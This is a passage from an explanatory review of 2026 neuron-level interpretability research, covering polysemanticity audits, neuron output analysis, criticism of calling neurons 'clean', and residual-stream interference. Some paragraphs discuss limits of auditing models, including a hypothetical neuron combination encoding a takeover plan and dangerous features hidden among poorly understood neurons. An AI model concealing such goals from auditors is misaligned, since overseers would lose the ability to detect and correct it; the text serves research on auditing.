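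Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, based on which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had only one group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had several. For instance, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second use for tornadoes. The researchers describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

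AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test is easy and a mixed neuron could also pass it. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what strong activations contribute.

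### What a neuron adds to the stream

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes when it fires, whereas most studies of polysemanticity examine what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used a tool called the J-lens to interpret each neuron's output vector. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

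One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. The neuron looks mixed when judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires omitted the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

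This is good evidence that few neurons push the model towards an unrelated concept whenever they contribute a relevant one. The test does not rule out neurons that contribute one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, because such neurons never contribute both at once. We also cannot tell from a clean output why a neuron fired. For example, an auditor who sees only that the "John" neuron is active cannot tell whether the model is processing scripture or stolen passwords.

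Shone and Dunlap also studied facts, which earlier work had found spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to that fact.

### Objections to the word "clean"

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he does not think the work significantly changes the overall picture.

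The choice of standard makes little difference to interference. Suppose a cat activates the V-shape neuron and a fur neuron equally, and a car activates the V-shape neuron and a wheel neuron equally. The directions for cat and car then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a dot-product readout for cars responds at half strength to a cat. Calling the shared neuron a V-shape detector explains the overlap but doesn't remove it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars. The reinterpretation changes whether the overlap looks arbitrary. An overlap based on a real resemblance is easier to predict and may also help the model, like the overlap between softness and kindness in word embeddings.

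Nanda also objects that interpreting neurons one at a time may be incomplete. In the example Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but the logic is sound, because neurons can carry a meaning in combination that none of them has separately. An auditor could therefore understand every individual neuron and still miss the features that matter most. Cammarata would presumably reply that nobody has found a convincing circuit that reads an arbitrary combination. That is a fair point about the published evidence, though such circuits would also be hard to find.

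The poles that nobody yet understands are also a problem for this auditor. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so even 2% of its poles is more than 65,000. The auditor has no reason to assume that the dangerous poles are among the readable 90%.

The results may also depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is most valuable in unanticipated situations, and proposes repeating the tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Unusual combinations of features tend to interfere most, so neurons should look most interpretable on ordinary text.

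### Readable neurons in a crowded stream

None of these audits measured interference in the residual stream. The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, which gives each dimension about 112 neurons. By the Welch bound, the root-mean-square overlap between their output directions is at least 0.0156. If 1% of the neurons have fired by the last layer, with equal strength and random signs of overlap, a dot product with an inactive neuron's direction typically gives

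$$\sqrt{4{,}588} \times 0.0156 \approx 1.05.$$

The false signal is then as strong as the true signal of an active neuron. Pooling all the layers is reasonable because Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The real figure could be much lower. Strengths vary, training can arrange for neurons that fire together to overlap less, and many neurons may write nearly the same thing, in which case their overlap is shared meaning and does no harm. But making every neuron readable would not change the bound. (The hundredfold difference that Arora and colleagues found between neurons and MLP outputs is not a measure of this overlap, since a mere rotation could also cause it.)

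Neurons that each represent one thing can still have connections that mix unrelated things. Turner and colleagues found a harmful link from "IN" to "utions", even though the meanings of both tokens are clear. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need separate tools for the residual stream and for attention, but treats MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable.

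### A stronger baseline for new designs

These findings weaken the case for a redesign whose main benefit is neurons that people can label. The people who rated SoLU's neurons had only a minute or two for each, and GPT-2 XL's score later rose enormously without any change to the model. Some of the advantage of SoLU, and of the Sparse Transformer under GPT-4o-mini, may therefore disappear once researchers apply the best available tools to both models in each comparison, because the ordinary model's score has more room to rise.

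The choice of coordinates matters as much as the tools. Gao and colleagues counted residual channels among the nodes of their circuits, which suits sparse models better than dense ones. Arora and colleagues changed circuit size a hundredfold by using neurons instead of MLP outputs. Some of the 16-fold advantage of weight-sparse models could therefore come from measuring the dense model in coordinates that suit it poorly. Repeating the comparison with neurons as the only MLP nodes, ranked by RelP, would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

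Tests of steering also need ordinary neurons as a baseline. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that the output vectors of ordinary neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An architecture meant to make steering easier should beat both sparse autoencoders and these neurons, which need no extra training.

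It is less clear how much of the improvement in ordinary models comes from scale and how much from architecture. The InceptionV1 experiments isolate the effect of architecture, but in an image classifier. Qwen3-32B scored higher than GPT-2 XL, but it differs in size, activation function and training data, and the audit counted poles. Auditors could settle this by training language models that differ in one respect at a time and rating their neurons without knowing which model each came from. If a gated activation function or a better training recipe accounts for most of the gain, developers already have it without extra compute. A design that takes ten or a hundred times as much compute would then have to offer something else, such as less overlap in the residual stream or a complete list of the features a layer uses.
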